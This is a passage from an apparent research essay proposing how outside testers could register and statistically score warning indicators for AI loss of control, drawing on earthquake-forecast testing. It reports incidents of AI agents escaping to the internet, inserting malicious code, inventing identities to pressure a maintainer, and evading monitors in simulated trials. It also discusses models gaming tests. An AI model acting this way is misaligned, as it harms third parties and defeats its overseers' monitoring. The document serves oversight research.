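The system then faced a live case in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later. Because the model was already online when the alert came, the alert could only warn of what the model might do next, as a foreshock can warn of a larger earthquake.

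## How could an AI warning indicator be registered and scored?

The capability levels that AI companies use lack several things CSEP requires of an earthquake forecast, including an end date and an independent judge. The protocol proposed below adds them. It is based on the earthquake experiments, and nobody has tried it yet.

### A sample registration

The hypothetical registration below concerns AI agents that ignore limits on what they may do. A testing body outside the AI companies would publish it before taking the first measurement.

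| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How often an AI agent crosses a boundary stated in its instructions |
| Measuring procedure | In the last week of each month, the testing body gives each developer's most capable model 2,000 contained tasks from a secret pool |
| Threshold | 20 or more crossings in the 2,000 tasks |
| Alarm duration | The whole of the next calendar month, for that developer only |
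| Systems covered | All agents run by ten named developers, including unreleased models, from January 2027 |
| Target event | An AI system that its developer cannot shut down within 72 hours causes at least 1,000 deaths |
| Substitute event | An agent tries to break into a computer system outside the company, whether or not a safeguard stops it |
| Source of outcomes | Logs of all agent activity, which the testing body searches equally in every month |
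| Reference model | Expects events in proportion to each developer's hours of agent activity |
| Adjudicator | Three outside experts who do not know which months were under alarm |
| Meaning of silence | A measured month without an alarm predicts fewer events than the reference model expects; an unmeasured month predicts nothing |
| Disputed outcomes | The strict wording decides the official score, and the testing body also publishes the score under the looser reading |
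| Score | Error diagram, binomial test at the 5% level, and gain per event over the reference model |
| Retirement | 31 December 2028, or earlier if the measurement stops working |

The target event has never happened, so any early score will come entirely from the substitute event, whose definition has to exclude trivial cases. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises a bill from September 2025 that would have the United States Department of Energy evaluate the risk of losing control of AI. In that summary, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction. On a literal reading, a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200 might qualify.

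Their own framework shows why the rule for disputed outcomes matters. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven indicators, such as deception and self-preserving behaviour, with warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The short description of Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

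The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the AI incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. In one of them, an agent in a cybersecurity test run by AISI tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The Institute identified three of its indicators in this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The incident would count as Level 4 if any one item in that level's description is enough, but not if every item is required, because AISI reported no resulting harm.

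Earthquake forecasters have also had trouble deciding whether an event counts. Michael and Werner describe a 30-year forecast for California, published in 1988, that covered segments of the San Andreas fault. The forecast passes the number test only if the Loma Prieta earthquake counts, and it is unclear whether that earthquake was on the fault.

A registration should also allow only one version of each alarm. Partway through the RTP experiment, its developers began announcing every alarm in two sizes, and Zechar and Zhuang had to choose which to score. They also warned that an algorithm whose settings change becomes a "moving target". In the sample scheme, any change to the procedure would need a new registration, and the old version would keep running until its retirement date.

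### Who should hold the test?

A developer that runs its own test can postpone a measurement, reinterpret a threshold or decide what to publish. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that companies routinely withhold the material needed to check claims that a model is below a threshold of concern. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends separating the duties of assessment teams from those of development teams. That should make assessments more objective, but both teams still work for the same company.

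*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger arrangement for studies of how much AI helps people cause harm. National AI safety institutes would keep the study plans in a repository with restricted access, and independent reviewers would examine the methods before anyone collected data. This would suit the sample registration, whose tasks must stay secret. But a body that runs agents can cause substitute events itself, so someone else should judge those events. The agent that invented identities, for example, did so during an institute's own test.

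The testing body would also need far more access than outside evaluators usually get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The sample scheme needs monthly access to each company's best model, even if unreleased, and to its activity logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies, which could lead to such access. If the scheme were voluntary, a developer could refuse a test when it expected a bad result, so the testing body should publish every refusal.

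### How the scheme compares with other proposals

Registering a plan in advance is standard in medical trials, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The paper also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that records whether an evaluation's developers made a public, time-stamped plan beforehand, including their criteria for choosing and excluding tasks.

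*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed protocol of these. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register all three before continuing. They may revise earlier decisions but must document and justify every departure from the plan. This makes selective reporting easier to detect without forcing a team to continue with a bad design.

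A test of a warning indicator needs stricter rules because it has so few events. A justified change to the plan may barely affect the result of a study with thousands of test questions, but in a test with six events, a justified change to the definition of one event can decide whether the indicator passes. PREP-Eval also mainly concerns evaluations of an AI system, whereas the sample registration is for predicting what will happen after the evaluation, so it also needs an alarm duration, a target event and a reference model.

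Scoring an indicator also depends on incident reports, which are still inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology found that disclosures of the 2026 incidents varied in how much detail they gave, with AISI's the most comprehensive, and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain. For the sample scheme, a report would need at least the time of the first unauthorised action, the model, the instructions it had received and the safeguards that were switched off. Scorers need the time to tell whether the incident happened during an alarm.

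### Scoring an invented first year

Suppose the scheme runs for 12 months with ten developers, which gives 120 developer-months. The indicator puts 18 of them under alarm, so τ = 18/120 = 0.15. The adjudicators confirm six substitute events, of which four fell inside alarms, so ν = 2/6 = 0.33. If an event were equally likely in every developer-month, the probability of catching at least four by luck would be

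15 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85² + 6 × 0.15⁵ × 0.85 + 0.15⁶ = 0.006

This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because developers use agents more in some months than in others. They may use their newest models most heavily, and those models may also cross the most boundaries in the test. Suppose the 18 alarm months were the busiest of the year and contained 40% of the events that the reference model expected. Then τ is 0.4 and the p-value rises to 0.18. The efficiency, 1 − (ν + τ), falls from 0.52 to 0.27, so the indicator may have detected little more than heavy use.

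Scoring should also compare the indicator with an automatic alarm that requires no testing, such as one that is on for the month after every major release. Suppose there were 18 major releases, and the months after them contained 35% of the expected events.

| Rule | Events caught | p if all months count equally | p if months count by expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary indicator | 4 of 6 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
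| Month after a major release | 3 of 6 | 0.047 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the indicator and its rival both pass at the 5% level, although the rival needs only a list of release dates. If the indicator's four hits include all three of the rival's, it caught one event in 12 months of testing that the rival missed. The testing body must register the rival in advance too.

A forecast version can use the same measurements. Suppose the reference model expected six events in total, 2.4 in the alarm months and 3.6 in the others. The registered forecast multiplies the reference rate by 1.5 during an alarm and by 2/3 at other times. It therefore expects 3.6 events in the alarm months and 2.4 in the rest, which also adds up to six. Since the totals are equal, the difference in log-likelihood depends only on where the events fell:

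(4 × ln 1.5 + 2 × ln ⅔) / 6 = 0.135 per event

The forecast gave the outcome about 14% more probability per event than the reference model did. If one of the four hits had fallen outside the alarms, the gain would have been exactly zero.

### Alarms that prevent their own target

A developer can respond to an alarm by pausing the model, but each event this prevents is one fewer hit for the indicator, so effective responses make the indicator look worse. Suppose the developers in the example had prevented three of the four events inside alarms this way. The record would then show one hit out of three events, and random alarms covering 15% of the months would do at least that well 39% of the time.

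One remedy is for the testing body to seal each alarm, recording it but not telling the developer until scoring is over. To prove later that it had not altered the record, the testing body could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record's text that changes if the text is edited. Each record would need to include a random string, because otherwise anyone could calculate the codes for "alarm" and "no alarm" and see which one matched. *PRML*, a small project seeking money on the funding site Manifund, is developing a tamper-evident record of this general kind for thresholds, metrics and datasets.

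Sealing gives the cleanest test, but it withholds a warning from people who might need it. While the indicator is unproven, the testing body does not know whether an alarm means anything, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. However, the people at risk may never have agreed to the experiment. In one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems whose owners had no connection with the test.

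Sealing is therefore defensible only for events that existing safeguards can be expected to stop. It should never replace a company's ordinary safety checks. If the testers see evidence of a specific danger, such as an agent planning to attack a named company, they must report it at once, even if that spoils the experiment. The registration should also set a level, say 100 crossings in 2,000 tasks, above which no alarm may be sealed.

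Testers can instead measure outcomes that occur before anyone intervenes. The sample registration counts attempted break-ins, so an attempt still counts if a safeguard blocks it. This works well if developers respond to an alarm by strengthening their safeguards, but it fails if they switch the model off, because the model then makes no attempts.

A third option is to score the indicator in contained trials, where nobody needs to step in. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They first used 29 tasks to score each model's misaligned motives, ability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases, such as an agent shutting down a competing program to free memory for itself. A case counted as a failure only if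 the agent completed the harmful objective and an AI model monitoring it did not notice.

The combined score correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. For individual models in individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. Even the 0.84 is uncertain, because it is based on only 13 models. Its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and that interval assumes the models are independent, although five of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

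The researchers also used the same framework to build both the score and the outcomes. Each scenario combines one kind of motive, one capability and one form of evasion from that framework. In one example, the instructions told the agent to keep a hidden copy of a piece of malware. A failure in that scenario may show obedience to a bad instruction more than a tendency to escape control. In a stronger test, one group would register the scores and another would design the scenarios without seeing the scores.

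Contained trials are the best place to start, because they can show that an indicator is useless without withholding a warning from anyone. But a model may detect that it is in a trial and behave differently, so an indicator that passes should then be tested on attempted break-ins in real use.

### Training against the indicator

Once an alarm has consequences, developers have a reason to keep their models below the threshold. They could do this by making the models safer, or just by training them to do well on the test.

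Huang and colleagues tried the honest version with one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it on examples that addressed the motives on which it had scored worst, including self-preservation and flattery. Its failure rate in the simulated cases fell from 0.32 to 0.25, while its average on five general benchmarks barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. Training on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but lowered the benchmark average to 83.5. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion to expect further lowered the failure rate of the model trained only on its worst motives, to 0.22.

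This is good evidence that an indicator can help developers find and fix weaknesses. But the training also changes what the indicator means. If the same training halved a model's score while its failures fell by only 22%, as they did here, a model that then scored just below the threshold would be more dangerous than an earlier model with the same score. The old alarm record would no longer apply to it.

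The testing body can make this harder by keeping its tasks secret and replacing some of them every month. It should also keep a second set of tasks that never triggers an alarm, so that developers gain nothing by training on it. If scores on the first set fall while those on the second stay the same, the models have probably learned the test. The registration should require the indicator to be retired then, because further data would only measure how well developers had adapted.

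### Few events, shared causes and missing reports

Six events a year are too few to test an indicator reliably. If the alarm months contain 40% of expected events, the indicator must catch at least five of the six to pass at the 5% level. An indicator that catches two thirds of events on average would pass in only about 35% of years. It would need about 25 events, or roughly four years at this rate, to have an 80% chance of passing.

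AI developers may replace their models many times in four years. To keep up, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how much a few models help people with harmful tasks, relating the results to the models' benchmark scores, and using that relation to estimate the danger of later versions. New experiments with people would spot-check the estimates. This method would save months of work, but it assumes that the relation between benchmarks and danger stays the same from one model to the next, and a change in that relation is one of the things a warning indicator ought to detect.

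Testers can instead keep the procedure fixed and let the models change, as CSEP does when it runs the same forecasting program through several earthquake sequences. The resulting record shows how well the procedure works across generations of models, but it cannot show whether the procedure works for the newest one. Testers would collect events faster if they added more developers, just as Molchan and Keilis-Borok describe seismologists adding more regions.

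Those events may not be independent, however. The Institute for Security and Technology found that in every incident it reviewed, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a path to the internet. Suppose three of the four hits in the example happened because three developers used the same faulty test environment. If those three count as one event, the indicator has two hits in four events, and the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.11 even with equal weights. The adjudicators should therefore group events by cause before they learn which months were under alarm. They could also recalculate the score with each developer left out in turn.

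Missing reports can make an indicator appear to have skill when it has none. Anthropic found its three incidents, the earliest from April, only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose the ten developers really had 20 events, of which three fell in alarm months, the number expected by chance. If an alarm makes staff search their logs more carefully, they may find all three events from alarm months but only three of the other 17. Three of the six recorded events would then be hits, with a p-value of 0.047. The sample registration therefore requires equally thorough searches in every month. Where the logs are too large for that, the testing body could search a random sample from months with and without alarms.

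### Do small events say anything about a catastrophe?

A critic could accept all these rules and still object that predicting attempted break-ins doesn't show that an indicator can predict a catastrophe. In the incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the agents seemed to be trying to complete the task at hand, or to appear to complete it, rather than pursuing any broader goal. A system that caused a catastrophe might have a different motive and hide it well. It might avoid small violations because they attract attention, in which case the indicator would be lowest when the danger was greatest.

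*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists as open questions which minor deviations are likely to be warning shots for graver events, and how far anyone can extrapolate from them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example from biology. Testers cannot see whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with an AI system's help, but they can check whether the system helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen, which is much easier than building the weapon.

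Substitute events can still test some of the steps that a catastrophe would require. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would probably have to use computers without permission. If an indicator cannot predict attempts to do that, there is little reason to trust it to predict what comes later. Failure on substitute events therefore counts against an indicator, even if success leaves open whether it can predict a catastrophe.

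Testers can also check whether an indicator works less well as events become more serious. They might register three levels in advance: blocked attempts, successful break-ins, and break-ins that cause serious damage. Suppose the indicator caught 60 of 100 blocked attempts, 10 of 20 successful break-ins, and 1 of 5 damaging ones. The falling share would be a reason to doubt the indicator for anything worse, though a weak one because the top level has only five events. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar check for harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A stand-in would first have to predict performance on other tasks of measured similarity, explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data. Only then would it be applied to less similar tasks.

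This reply covers only catastrophes that involve those steps. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions. People might hand over that influence willingly, without any break-in. An indicator for that danger would need different substitute events, such as failed attempts by managers to reverse an AI system's decisions.

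Because of this objection, a good score on substitute events cannot validate an indicator for catastrophes. The test is still useful because it can eliminate bad indicators and show where the good ones begin to fail. The registration should explain why its author expects the substitute and target events to share a cause, and what result would show that they do not.

### Acting before the evidence is in

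Whether an indicator works and whether to act on it are separate questions. In Molchan's theory, an alarm is worthwhile when the expected rate of target events is above β/α, the loss from the alarm divided by the loss from a missed event. This rule does not require the indicator to have a significant p-value.

Suppose a one-month pause would cost a developer and its customers $1 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The threshold is then a risk of 1 in 10,000 per month. The ordinary risk is 1 in 100,000, so no pause is justified. Now an unvalidated indicator sounds. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the indicator is genuine, in which case an alarm means the risk is 100 times higher, and an 80% chance that it is worthless. The risk for the coming month is

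0.2 × 1/1,000 + 0.8 × 1/100,000 = 0.000208

or about 1 in 4,800. That is above the threshold, so the developer should pause even though the indicator is probably worthless. On these figures, pausing is justified whenever the chance that the indicator is genuine exceeds 9%.

The calculation assumes that a pause prevents the catastrophe entirely. If a pause works only half of the time, the indicator must have at least a 19% chance of being genuine, twice the original threshold, and the developer's 20% would barely justify a pause. All of these probabilities are opinions, and someone who assumes a large enough loss can justify a response to almost any signal.

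A cheaper response needs less evidence. Having staff watch every agent for a month might cost $10 million and, if fully effective, would lower the threshold to 1 in a million. On these figures the ordinary risk is already ten times that, so the developer should be watching its agents even without an alarm. The threshold should also vary between companies. When Molchan and Keilis-Borok extended the theory to several regions, they gave each region its own threshold, based on the losses an alarm would cause there. Likewise, a developer that can pause with little disruption should do so at a lower risk than one whose model runs hospital systems.

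A warning from an unvalidated indicator can justify extra caution, but a lack of warnings cannot justify reducing existing precautions. If a company removes safeguards because the boundary test found only five crossings, it is relying on the indicator to catch nearly every dangerous month, and six events are too few to establish that it does. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in studies of harmful uses of AI, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. A study with no sign of danger should then count as reassurance only if its results rule out effects above a limit set in advance.
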